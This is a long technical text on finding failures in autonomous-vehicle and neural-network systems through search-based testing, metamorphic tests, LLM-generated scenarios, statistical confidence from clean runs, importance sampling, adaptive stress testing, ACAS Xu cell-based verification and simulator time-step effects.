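Of two passing runs, the one with the lower robustness value came closer to failing, so a program can use these values to search for a failure. The program runs a scenario, changes some parameters, runs the new version and compares the two values. A common procedure is simulated annealing, which always keeps a change that lowers the value and sometimes keeps one that raises it, so that the search does not get stuck near a mediocre result. It keeps changes that raise the value less and less often as the search goes on.

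Suppose that the pedestrian has stopped in the example car's lane, and that the car brakes as before, half a second after detection and at 7.5 m/s². An invented search on the 2 m requirement could go like this:

| Run | Car's speed | Coat | Detector finds the pedestrian at | Closest approach | Robustness value | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 m/s | Light grey | 25.6 m | 3.1 m | +1.1 | Starts here |
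| 2 | 14.5 m/s | Light grey | 25.6 m | 4.3 m | +2.3 | Returns to run 1 |
| 3 | 15.0 m/s | Dark grey | 24.7 m | 2.2 m | +0.2 | Keeps the change |
| 4 | 15.0 m/s | Black | 23.9 m | 1.4 m | −0.6 | Reports a violation |

The program needs no knowledge of how the detector works, only the result of each run.

In 2018 Tuncali and colleagues compared three methods of choosing 200 simulations of their street scene, in which a pedestrian walks out between parked cars and then turns back. The car relied on camera images and a detection network called SqueezeDet. One method chose all parameters at random. The other two began with the 47 runs of the covering array and used the remaining 153 to vary positions and walking speed around the most promising runs, one at random and the other by simulated annealing.

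The car's controller was simple, so plain failures were easy to find. The team therefore looked for "glancing" cases, in which the car barely hits or barely misses something and the robustness value is close to zero. Over 20 trials of each method, the covering array with annealing came closest to zero on average, and purely random choice was furthest from it. This is reasonable early evidence for combining covering arrays with annealing, though it comes from one scene and one prototype controller.

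The 2019 study counted violations instead. In the first scenario, a pedestrian crossed in front of parked cars, and the covering array consisted of 195 runs. For each requirement, the team then allowed up to 300 more simulations, starting from the runs that had come closest to failing.

| Requirement | Violations in the 195 runs | Further violations found by search |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | 67 | 5 |
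| Timely detection of visible objects | 65 | 8 |
| No collision soon after poor detection | 67 | 12 |

The covering array produced far more violations per run than the search, but this is not a fair comparison because the search started from cases that the car had passed. In two other scenarios, the team used search alone. The search took 58 simulations to find a collision that followed poor detection at a junction, and 232 to find a turn in which the car released its brakes three times in under half a second.

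Many engineers find temporal logic hard to write. *Search-based Testing of Simulink Models with Requirements Tables* (Formica, George and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a tool that reads requirements from a table, where each row has a precondition, an optional duration and a postcondition. A row for a steam condenser, for example, requires the temperature to be above 79.3 whenever the steam flow has been at least 4 for five seconds. The tool turns the rows into a single value similar to the robustness value and searches for a run that makes it negative.

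Formica and colleagues paired different versions of three control models with requirements tables in 60 combinations and ran ten searches on each. They found a violation in 51 combinations, or 85%. Ten other tools in a recent competition had rates from 33% to 100%, but on different sets of problems, so the figures are only loosely comparable. The three models are conventional controllers. They left out the competition's neural-network problem because its requirements nest time operators in ways that are hard to express in the tables.

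The most useful result came from a side experiment, in which Formica and colleagues replaced simulated annealing with random choice.

| Model | Average simulations to a violation, annealing | Average simulations to a violation, random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic transmission | 73.4 | 25.9 |
| Cruise controller | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| Example from the Simulink documentation | 24.1 | 39.0 |
| One transmission problem with narrower input ranges | 147.5 | 402.8 |

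Random choice was faster on two of the three models because failures were common there. Throttle settings above 90%, for instance, were likely to break the transmission's speed limits, and random choice soon picks such settings. When the team narrowed the ranges for one transmission problem to make failures rarer, annealing still succeeded in all ten searches, but random choice in only five. Guided search therefore seems to help mainly with systems that rarely fail.

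A search that finds no violation is weak evidence that none exists. Annealing found no violation for nine combinations. In five of them, the model cannot violate its requirement. Formica and colleagues thought three others were probably impossible to violate, but random choice found a violation for one of those in one search out of ten. For the ninth combination, random choice found a violation in all ten searches, while annealing found none in ten.

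*Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study* (Moghadam, Borg and colleagues, 2022) tests a neural lane-keeping system by varying the shape of the road, and compares its new methods with five tools from a 2021 competition. Most of the new methods are evolutionary. A program keeps a population of roads, selects those on which the car strays furthest from the lane centre, then mixes and slightly alters them to produce the next generation. With a loose speed limit, one of these methods caused considerably more failures than the five competition tools. Under stricter conditions, every new method still found some failures, while some of the competition tools found none.

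### Comparing outputs when no correct answer is known

Searches guided by robustness values need a source of truth, such as a simulator that contains the true positions. Metamorphic tests do not, so they can be used with data such as unlabelled photographs. They compare outputs for related inputs. The engineer supplies some inputs, a way of changing them and a rule for how the outputs should then relate, and the test reports the pairs of outputs that break the rule.

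If the engineer mirrors a street photograph, for example, the detector's boxes should move to the mirrored positions. If the detector finds a pedestrian in only the original, at least one of the two results is wrong, even if nobody knows which. The same idea works for whole simulations, where changing only the colour of a pedestrian's coat should leave the car stopping at nearly the same place.

*Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation* (Brower-Sinning, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) describes closely related tests, although it does not use the term "metamorphic". Its example is an app that identifies flowers for visitors to a botanical garden. The app must cope with blurred photographs, so the tester makes three blurred copies of the test set, from slight to strong blur, and checks whether the app identifies the flowers as often as in the sharp originals. Another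 test removes the red, green or blue channel, because the garden's loaned devices sometimes lose one.

These tests compare success rates, so unlike a pure metamorphic test they still need labels. The app passes unless a statistical test finds a significant difference between its success rates on blurred and sharp images. It could therefore pass despite a considerable difference if the tester used too few photographs to detect it. A limit on the acceptable drop, such as two percentage points, would avoid this.

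Metamorphic tests cannot reveal an error that occurs in both outputs. A detector that never reports a pedestrian would pass the mirror test on every image. The rule may also be false for some inputs. Strong blur can hide a distant pedestrian completely, making "no pedestrian" the only reasonable answer, and mirroring a road sign produces reversed text that no real sign would show. The method therefore works best with small changes that a person would judge irrelevant.

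### Starting from hazards and known defects

The methods so far vary a scene to see whether something goes wrong. Engineers can also start with a harmful outcome or a typical defect and work back to a test. In *Simulation Driven Design and Test for Safety of AI Based Autonomous Vehicles*, Singh, Hari and colleagues begin with hazards and safety goals, as ISO 26262 does, and create a set of driving scenarios for each goal. They then disturb perception's output during simulation to see how much error the car can tolerate.

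Singh and colleagues choose the disturbances using guide words from HAZOP, a long-established hazard analysis method: "more", "less", "early", "late", "no" and "other than". The engineer applies each word to a quantity in the system. In the pedestrian example, "late" could mean the detector reports the person four frames after the last safe moment. The car then loses 3 m of braking distance and hits the pedestrian at 6.7 m/s. "More" could mean the reported distance is 3 m too large, which has the same result if the braking logic relies on that distance. They suggest treating errors with a similar effect on safety as equivalent, so that one simulation can replace several.

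This procedure produces tests and also helps derive the detector's requirement from the car's. By recording which sequences of errors the car survives, an engineer can find the limit that perception errors must stay within in that scenario. The procedure can require a very large number of runs, because a ten-second run at 20 images a second has 200 moments at which an error can occur, and each can involve several objects. Singh and colleagues propose ways to reduce the number of runs, such as ignoring objects that cannot collide with the car, but they do not report measured results.

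Guide words can also be applied to the scene in front of a camera. Sahu and Carlan mention CV-HAZOP, a method in which applying "more" to the strength of a light source suggests overexposed objects. Their own process starts from classes of defect, such as poor coverage of the operating conditions or sensitivity to noise. The tester picks a measure for one class, adds data where it shows a gap, and checks whether the network does worse on the new data. If it does, the new data are useful tests, and the tester moves on to another class.

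Sahu and Carlan applied the process to a network that recognises stop signs. It missed 3.3% of the signs in the original images and 32.6% after they added artificial snow. Deliberately designed noise made the network detect a stop sign where there was none in 25.8% of attempts. They also altered images to activate combinations of neurons that the original test set had not activated, and the network missed 98.3% of the signs in those images.

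The snow result identifies a probable weakness. The last figure is much harder to interpret, because a process that rewards drops in performance will also reward images so distorted that they resemble nothing a camera would record. Sahu and Carlan accept that testers should check whether deliberately designed noise could occur in operation, and that further research must establish whether synthetic images can replace collected ones. Hazard and defect lists also have a more basic limit, because they contain only what somebody has experienced or imagined.

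### Scenarios written by language models

Accident reports and traffic laws contain much of this experience in ordinary prose, which experts used to translate into scenarios by hand. Since about 2023, researchers have used large language models to turn a regulation or crash report into a scenario with a pass criterion.

Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026), in *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, used a US government database of more than 2,500 crash reports, which contain both a written summary and a sketch. Language models often make syntax errors or invent details when they write simulator code directly, so the team had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, fill in a structured form with fields for the weather, the road, the vehicles and the traffic violation. The same model then checked each entry against the report. Ordinary software turned the finished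 form into a scenario for the CARLA simulator, using probability distributions for details the report left open, such as exact speeds.

When checked against forms that people had prepared, the model's entries were 100% correct for the surroundings and the road, 98% for the vehicles' movements and 97% for the broken rule. The team then ran 2,000 variations with Autoware, an open-source driving program, controlling the vehicle. The runs consistently reproduced the intended violations, such as crossing into the opposite lane or running a red light. Autoware may have a consistent weakness, or the scenarios may have made the violations hard to avoid.

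The method can only produce tests that its form can describe. The published form allows only cars and trucks as road users, and only day and night as times, which the software sets to noon and 10 p.m. Engineers would have to extend it before they could turn a report of a pedestrian struck at dusk into a faithful test. The 3% error rate in the broken-rule field also matters more than it may seem, because that field serves as the oracle, and a mistake there can make a correct run count as a failure or a failure count as a pass.

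Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation*, generated test scenarios from traffic laws. One language model extracts the road users and the forbidden action from a law, and a second turns them into a list of conditions for a violation. An evolutionary search then varies the scenario until the driving software breaks the law. Laws that concern the same place share a search, such as those against passing a stop line on yellow and on red, which differ only in the state of the traffic light.

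The team tested Apollo, another open-source driving program, on ten regulations. Their tool, SLaFE, produced violations of all ten, taking 5.1 minutes for each on average. The best earlier tool, VioHawk, produced violations of nine and took 9.0 minutes, while the others produced violations of at most three. SLaFE is substantially faster, but a difference of one regulation in ten is too small to establish that it covers more of the law than VioHawk.

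The study also makes a mistake in formalising the rule that cars must not enter a crossing while a pedestrian is using it. Liu and colleagues first state that the pedestrian has to be on the crossing, but their combined formula omits this condition. Taken literally, the formula would count a violation whenever a car drove over a crossing while somebody was walking anywhere nearby. The tool may or may not contain the same error, but people as well as language models can omit a condition when translating a law into a formula, so someone has to check each formula against the law.

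*ROMAN* (2026) has broader coverage, with violation scenarios for all 81 clauses of a formal version of Chinese traffic law. It uses a purpose-built neural network to compose the traffic and a language model to rate how risky each kind of violation is. Its high-risk violation rate was 18.25%, a modest lead over the earlier tool ABLE (15.5%) and a large one over LawBreaker (1.75%). The comparison would favour ROMAN if the language model's ratings also decided which violations counted as high-risk, because ROMAN used those ratings as its target.

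These studies make a good case that language models can remove much of the manual work, but they are less convincing on whether the resulting tests are the important ones. Laws describe what drivers must not do, and crash reports describe how human drivers failed. Neither is likely to describe a failure such as a learned detector overlooking a pedestrian because of white trousers.

### What a violation proves

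A single violation proves that the system can fail, at least in the simulator and as the chosen formula defines failure. This remains true however many other runs pass, and an engineer can replay the violation to look for its cause. It does not show how often the failure would occur on the road.

In the 2019 study, the car broke the no-collision requirement in 67 of 195 runs, or 34%, but this proportion does not estimate how often it would collide in traffic. Tuncali and colleagues chose clothing colours and speeds that they expected to be difficult, and a covering array includes rare values whether or not they matter in traffic. A guided search distorts the proportion further because it is designed to find failures. The tester's choice of input ranges also affects the results. In the experiment by Formica and colleagues, narrower ranges halved the success of random search although the controller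 had not changed. To estimate a failure rate, testers have to weight scenarios by how often they occur.

Some violations involve situations that hardly ever occur. The pedestrian in the 2019 study could cross at up to 6 m/s (almost 22 km/h), which is a fast run. Nothing in the search excludes such speeds if they lower the robustness value. Engineers can narrow the ranges or exclude impossible combinations, but if they cut too much, they lose the rare cases they were looking for.

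In other cases no car could have met the requirement. Tuncali and colleagues warn that if the requirement is only "do not collide", a search that controls the other road users will steer them into the car. The pedestrian scenario has a milder version of this problem. The team timed it so that the car, at its initial speed, would be 1.4 s away when the pedestrian was directly in front of it. If a car with the example's brakes and half-second delay first detected the pedestrian at that moment, it could stop in time only from 13.5 m/s or less, and the tested speeds ranged from 10 to 30 m/s. The car may have been able to see the pedestrian earlier, and the pedestrian may have walked clear, but some of the 67 collisions were quite possibly unavoidable.

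One remedy is to write a better requirement, such as the rule against a collision soon after poor detection. This rule selects crashes in which perception probably played a part, though Tuncali and colleagues point out that it establishes only a correlation. Glancing collisions are also useful, because a car that barely hit something could probably have avoided it with a slightly better reaction.

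Singh and colleagues use a reference driver instead. They keep only scenarios that a car would survive if it followed the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for how drivers adjust their speed to the vehicle ahead. This removes many crashes that nobody could have prevented. But the formula covers only acceleration and braking, so the filter may also discard scenarios that a car could have survived by steering.

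## Failures that lie between the tested scenarios

A test suite runs only finitely many concrete scenarios and leaves nearly all possible scenarios untested. The sampling gap is the behaviour that the tests miss as a result. When every test passes, how much a tester can infer about the untested scenarios depends on how they chose the tested ones and what else they know about the system.

### What clean random runs show

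Suppose a tester picks scenarios at random, in the proportions in which they occur in traffic, and the car fails in a share *p* of them. If the runs are independent, the probability that all *N* runs pass is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If the car fails in one scenario out of 1,000, a campaign of 1,000 runs therefore has a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, of ending without a single failure.

To find how many clean runs are enough, the tester chooses an acceptable chance of being misled, commonly 5%, and solves (1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05 for *N*. The solution is *N* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), or 2,995 runs for *p* = 0.1%. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p* when *p* is small, *N* is approximately 3/*p*.

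After 3,000 clean runs, testers can state with "95% confidence" that the failure rate is below 0.1%. This means a car with a higher rate would pass all 3,000 runs less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the car's failure rate is below 0.1%. If one run fails, testers need about 4,740 runs in total to support the same statement. If engineers then repair the fault, they have a new system and, strictly speaking, have to start the runs again.

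Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million requires three million runs without a failure. At ten seconds each, they take 347 days on one machine or three and a half days on a hundred. Measuring a failure rate takes far more runs than showing that it is below a limit. According to *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019), estimating a probability of 0.1% with a relative error of 1% takes ten million runs. The relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures, so an error of 1% requires 10,000 failures.

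All of this assumes that scenarios are drawn at random, in the proportions expected in operation. Runs from a covering array or a guided search do not meet that assumption, however many of them pass, and a simulator that never produces dusk cannot provide evidence about how the component behaves at dusk.

### The same formula in road miles

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) applied this reasoning to road tests, treating each mile as one run. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles driven in the United States. The table shows how many miles are needed to support three claims about a driverless fleet, each at 95% confidence.

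| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers (if no such event occurs) | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The measured rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers (if it is truly 20% lower) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 275 million miles are 3/*p* for *p* = 1.09 in 100 million. Limiting the error to 20% requires observing 96 deaths, which a fleet as safe as human drivers would have in 8.8 billion miles. The distance in the last row gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and 400 years to cover 8.8 billion.

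No known fleet had a hundred cars when Kalra and Paddock wrote, and fleets have grown a great deal since. By February 2026 Waymo had driven nearly 200 million driverless miles, more than any distance in the table for injuries or crashes, but 8.8 billion miles is still 44 times as far. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a system-safety mailing list, points out that how much confidence miles without failures add also depends on how much the developer could justify beforehand.

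Miles driven are also a crude measure of testing, because many of them don't challenge the system. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two vehicles approaching a merge at the same speed. If the danger zone extends 5 m to either side of the merge point, the vehicles can collide only if their distances from that point differ by 10 m or less. When the difference is larger, a car that merges without checking for traffic will still pass the test.

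### Why a grid can do worse

Many engineers prefer a grid of evenly spaced parameter values to random scenarios. With six parameters and ten values each, the grid has 1,000,000 scenarios, which take about 116 days to run on one machine at ten seconds each.

A million grid runs can all miss a large failure region. Suppose one of the six parameters is the height of the sun, from 0° to 90° in steps of 10°, and a reflection in the lens hides the pedestrian whenever the sun is between 12° and 18°. The million runs use only ten different heights, and none of these falls between 10° and 20°, so every run passes. If the tester drew the sun's height at random instead, nearly every run would try a new height. The band covers 6.7% of the range, so 44 random runs would have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once.

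Grids are better than random sampling at finding compact failure regions. If a region is a box at least as wide as the grid spacing in all six parameters, it must contain a grid point. The smallest such box fills 1/9⁶ (1/531,441) of the space, and a million random runs would miss it about 15% of the time. Random points also cluster and leave holes. By a formula in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026), it takes about 17 million random runs to have a 95% chance of placing at least one in each of a million equal cells. Choosing one random point inside each cell combines even coverage with varied values, but it still tests only one point per cell.

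### When a test covers its surroundings

A passed test also covers nearby scenarios if the tester knows a Lipschitz constant, which is a bound on how much the outcome can change per unit of change in the input. If this bound is *L* and a run passed with a margin *m*, then every scenario within a distance *m*/*L* of that run's scenario also passes.

The example car's brakes satisfy this condition. The car needs 0.5*v* + *v*²/15 metres to stop from speed *v*, and up to 15 m/s this distance grows by at most 2.5 m for each additional m/s. Suppose the car must stop at least 2 m short of the pedestrian, and it stops 3 m short in a run at 14 m/s. The margin is 1 m, so the car also passes at every speed within 1/2.5 = 0.4 m/s of the tested one, as long as the detector finds the pedestrian at the same distance.

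The same reasoning can extend a result proven for a network on one set of inputs to nearby inputs. In an example from *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (2020), a network's output stays between 1 and 8 for a certain set of inputs, and its Lipschitz constant is 100. If new inputs are at most 0.02 outside that set, the output can change by at most 2, so it stays between −1 and 10, within the permitted range of −10 to 10.

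Such a guarantee requires a very large number of tests when the constant is large. With *L* = 100 and a margin of 1, each test covers 0.01 on either side, so a parameter with a range of 1 needs 50 values. Six such parameters need 50⁶ runs, or almost 16 billion. With *L* = 1,000, they need a million times as many. *ModelGuard* (2021) rejects a grid of this kind because it becomes too large as parameters are added.

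The outputs of most neural networks change continuously with their inputs, so there is a bound on how fast they can change, but *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) notes that a tight bound is hard to estimate. A loose bound is valid but may require more tests than anyone could run. The decision made from the network's output usually has no such bound. A detector's confidence may fall smoothly as a pedestrian's coat gets darker, but at the threshold the decision changes abruptly from "pedestrian" to "no pedestrian".

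Collisions also cause jumps, because a car that clears a wall by a centimetre drives on, while one that touches it stops or spins. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* proves a coverage guarantee for systems with a known bound and notes that the guarantee does not cover a wall. Many searches use the closest distance to a pedestrian as a robustness value. This distance changes more smoothly than the verdict "collision", but it also jumps if the car switches from waiting to going first.

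An autopilot that passes a hard test can fail an easier version of it. Li and colleagues tested eight open-source autopilots, four learned end to end and four modular, in merges, lane changes and two kinds of junction. After an autopilot had passed a test, they moved the other vehicles further away. All four end-to-end autopilots caused safety failures in some of these easier cases, at rates of 1.7% to 7.3% in the affected manoeuvres. Of the modular ones, only Apollo did so, in 3.9% of lane-change tests.

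They also restarted tests from the middle of a successful run. In one run, CARLA's built-in autopilot started at 5.0 m/s, accelerated and crossed a junction safely ahead of an approaching vehicle. At one point before crossing, it was travelling at 6.3 m/s and the other vehicle was 20.75 m from the conflict point. When a new test started with the same positions and speeds, the autopilot accelerated more gently and collided. Its decision evidently depended on something other than the recorded positions and speeds, so the first test did not show that the autopilot would be safe when starting from a scene that looked identical.

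### Importance sampling

If failures are rare, testers can use importance sampling, which means drawing scenarios from a skewed distribution that favours dangerous ones. To correct for the skew, they weight each failure by the scenario's probability in real traffic divided by its probability in the skewed distribution. The sum of these weights divided by the number of runs estimates the real failure rate.

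Suppose one encounter in 1,000 involves a dark coat at dusk on a wet road, and the car fails in 10% of these encounters and in no others. The true failure rate is then one in 10,000, and 1,000 ordinary random runs would contain no failures about 90% of the time. If the tester instead uses the dangerous combination in half of the 1,000 runs, about 50 runs will fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001, which is the true rate. The typical error is about 14%, and ordinary sampling would need about 526,000 runs to match that accuracy.

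The tester in this example already knew where the danger was. The cross-entropy method searches for it automatically. It runs a batch of scenarios, selects the most dangerous, shifts the sampling distribution towards them and repeats. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) uses this method to choose the skewed distribution for lane changes. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), the method produced dangerous runs up to 18 times as often as ordinary sampling and gave more precise estimates of a probability near one in 100,000. That gain is useful but far smaller than the factor of 526 in the idealised example.

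Subset simulation splits a rare event into less rare stages. If one run in ten brings the car within 10 m of a pedestrian, one in ten of those brings it within 5 m, and so on through five stages, the last stage has a probability of 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. New runs start from variations of those that reached the previous stage, so each stage needs only enough runs to measure a probability of about 10%. Practitioners consulted for *From Research to Practice* (2026) already used similar techniques, but said that scenario spaces with many parameters were a key limitation.

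The rarest events so far come from tests of AI agents, not vehicles. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) changed a model's weights to make it produce a chosen rare action more often, then corrected for the change. They evaluated the method on more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion.

Importance sampling is unreliable when the skewed distribution includes too little of a region where the system fails. Suppose the example car also fails in half of all encounters with a low sun, which make up another 0.1% of traffic. The true failure rate is now 0.06%, six times the earlier estimate. If the skewed distribution contains no low sun, the estimate stays at 0.01% and its apparent error stays at 14%.

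Including the low sun very rarely is hardly better. If it appears in one run out of 100,000, each failure in such a run has a weight of 100. About 99% of campaigns with 1,000 runs would contain no such run and would give a failure rate of 0.01%. A campaign with one low-sun failure would give about 10%. The average over many campaigns would be correct, but nobody runs enough of them to benefit.

### Adaptive stress testing

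Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable way a system can fail, instead of estimating how often it fails. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) give a learning program control of the system's surroundings. At every time step, the program chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a turn by another aircraft, and the simulator computes what happens next.

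The program receives a score for each run. The score includes the sum of the logarithms of the disturbances' probabilities, so unlikely disturbances lower it more than likely ones. If the run ends without a failure, the program also loses points in proportion to the closest distance between the aircraft. A failure may earn a bonus. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure gets the highest score. Over many runs, the program learns which choices raise its score.

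Lee and colleagues applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend. They chose 100 encounters between two aircraft and ran 2,000 simulations of each. In 18 encounters, the search found a near mid-air collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 30 m vertically and 152 m horizontally of each other. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, ordinary random simulation found none. Many of the failures involved very unlikely pilot behaviour, such as first manoeuvring against the advice. But in encounters between three aircraft, the search found cases in which all three received conflicting messages and none moved out of the way. The developers already knew of this problem and were addressing it.

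The method can also compare two systems by searching for encounters in which only one fails. Across 2,700 encounters, Lee and colleagues found 28 near-collisions that occurred with ACAS X but not with its predecessor TCAS, and 39 that occurred only with TCAS. Such a search could reveal new failures in a retrained network.

Until recently, tests of these methods on cars used simple driving programs that fail often. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried two of them, adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based failure sampling, on the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cut in front of the truck, and the methods disturbed the truck's perception of that vehicle's position. Diffusion-based failure sampling repeatedly trains a generative model on the 30% of disturbances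 that brought the vehicles closest together. Both methods had 1,000 training runs before the evaluation in the table.

| Method | Evaluation runs | Runs with a collision | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random disturbances | 2,000 | 0 | 26 hours |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | 5.5 hours |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | About 3% | 3.9 hours |

None of the 2,000 runs failed, so the zero-failure formula gives 95% confidence that the truck collides in less than 0.15% of runs with this scenario and noise. The 94.6% rate does not contradict this, because it applies to disturbances that the program had learned to choose for their effect.

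Adaptive stress testing is probably less effective than it looks in the table. Its collisions followed a similar pattern, a problem known as mode collapse, and required disturbances that were much less likely than those from the diffusion method. The diffusion method found only nine collisions, but they were more varied. Avoiding four of them would have required more braking than the truck could deliver, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

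Such a search can miss a failure altogether through mode collapse, in which the program keeps to a high-reward pattern it has already found and seldom tries distant parts of the space. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that when a search ends without finding a failure, as happened in 82 of their 100 encounters, nobody knows whether none was reachable or the program missed it. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) counters the problem by also rewarding variety, and reports finding up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other learning-based methods. The method still chooses individual scenarios, so it cannot rule out a failure between them.

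### From points to cells: ACAS Xu

Some analyses avoid this limit by examining whole cells of inputs at once. Researchers have developed many of them on ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X that advises unmanned aircraft on turning. Its designers stored the advice in a huge table, then compressed it by a factor of about 1,000 into 45 small neural networks. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and five outputs (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right). The previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude determine which network is used.

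Testing a point means running a network on exact values, such as a distance of 5,000 m, while analysing a cell means computing the outputs the network can produce for all distances from 5,000 to 5,100 m, combined with a range for every other input. Interval arithmetic is one way to do this. If a neuron computes 2*a* − *b*, and both *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1, its output must lie between −1 and 2. In *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems*, Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2020) pass such ranges through a whole network and then through the equations of motion. If the resulting set contains no unsafe state, every scenario in the cell is safe.

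The computed set is usually too large. If *a* and *b* in the example always have the same value, the true output lies between 0 and 1, but the computed range is −1 to 2. An overlap with the unsafe states may therefore be a false alarm, and the engineer has to divide the cell and try again.

Such analyses have found faults in the ACAS Xu networks. One property states that if the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" must never have the highest score. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) reports that 34 of the 45 networks violate it. The paper also measures the extent of the violation, whereas conventional solvers stop at the first counterexample. For one network, it proves that at least 2.35% of the relevant inputs violate the property.

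These are open-loop results about single pieces of advice. Whether the aircraft collide depends on a long sequence of advice and movement. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop under favourable assumptions: perfect sensors, immediate obedience to the advice, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They worked backwards from the collision:

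1. They divided all collision states into 1,267,200 cells by position, speeds, heading, previous advice and whether the aircraft were changing relative altitude.
2. For each cell, they computed exactly which states could have led to it one second earlier.
3. They rounded those states to a fixed set of values, ran the network once on each value, and kept the states in which it gave the advice that led to the collision.
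4. They repeated this second by second until no earlier states remained, which proved the cell unreachable, or until the aircraft were more than 18.5 km apart, where encounters begin.

Rounding gives every state in a cell the same network input, so one network run covers the whole cell. It affects only the aircraft states, not the numbers inside the network. When Bak and Tran found a path to a collision, they replayed it with the unrounded system. If that system stayed safe, they made the cells smaller.

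The analysis usually found real collisions in the original system within a minute. In one, the unmanned aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180° to 180°. The intruder's direction had barely changed, but the network's input had jumped from one end of its range to the other. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause.

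For comparison, they also ran 150 million random simulations of encounters at constant relative altitude and 150 million in which the altitude difference was closing. The constant-altitude encounters produced an average of 17 collisions per 1.5 million runs, while the closing encounters produced only 0.07. At that rate, a campaign of 1.5 million runs, the size of an earlier official evaluation, would have found no collisions about 93% of the time.

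| Type of encounter | Fastest own aircraft in a collision, random runs | Fastest own aircraft in a collision, cell analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Constant relative altitude | 138 m/s | 269 m/s |
| Closing altitude difference | 105 m/s | 294 m/s |

Random simulation showed that the system was unsafe, but suggested that only slow aircraft were in danger. The cell analysis found collisions at more than twice the speed. Bak and Tran also used it to prove, in 32 minutes, that the system with rounded inputs has no collisions at own speeds from 305 to 366 m/s, which no number of simulations could have proved.

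Later work has widened what such proofs can cover. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) studied networks that advise pilots to climb or descend. It either proved them safe for encounters of any length or listed every counterexample, taking 47 to 300 seconds.

None of this transfers easily to the pedestrian detector. Dividing five inputs into ten ranges each gives 100,000 cells, but dividing the pixels of a million-pixel image the same way would give 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Even for ACAS Xu, Bak and Tran's proof applies to the rounded system under ideal conditions, and the proof checks for collisions only once a second.

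## Failures that lie between time steps

A simulator computes a scenario only at separate instants, so a test can run a scenario that contains a failure and still miss it. Bak and Tran's aircraft analysis checks for a collision once a second, and two aircraft approaching each other at 300 m/s cover 300 m between checks. Street traffic simulations use much shorter intervals, but the distances that matter are also much smaller.

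### Four clocks in one test

A simulated driving test has at least four clocks, which can run at different rates. The table lists typical settings for the example car, which travels at 15 m/s.

| Clock | What happens at each tick | Example setting | Distance travelled between ticks | What a coarse setting can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics step | The simulator updates positions and speeds | 0.01 s | 0.15 m | Errors in braking distance |
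| Sensor frame | The camera delivers an image | 0.05 s | 0.75 m | Brief glimpses and flickering lights |
| Control period | The driving software issues a new command | 0.05 s | 0.75 m | Late reactions and overshoot |
| Check interval | The test software evaluates the pass criterion | 0.1 s | 1.5 m | Brief violations |

A coarse physics step can let a test pass when the real car would crash. Suppose the simulator uses a step of 0.1 s, and in each step it lowers the car's speed, then moves the car at the new speed for the whole step. Braking from 15 m/s at 7.5 m/s², the simulated car stops after 14.25 m, although the correct distance is 15 m. The example car has exactly 14.25 m left when its detector finds the pedestrian one frame late, so the simulated car stops just in time, but the real car would hit the pedestrian at about 3.4 m/s. A step of 0.01 s reduces the error from 75 cm to 7.5 cm.

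The sensor clock matters most when something is visible only briefly. If a pedestrian is visible for 0.04 s in the gap between two vans, a simulated camera may take no image in that time. The real camera can miss that pedestrian too, so the simulated one should run at the real frame rate rather than the highest rate the computer can manage.

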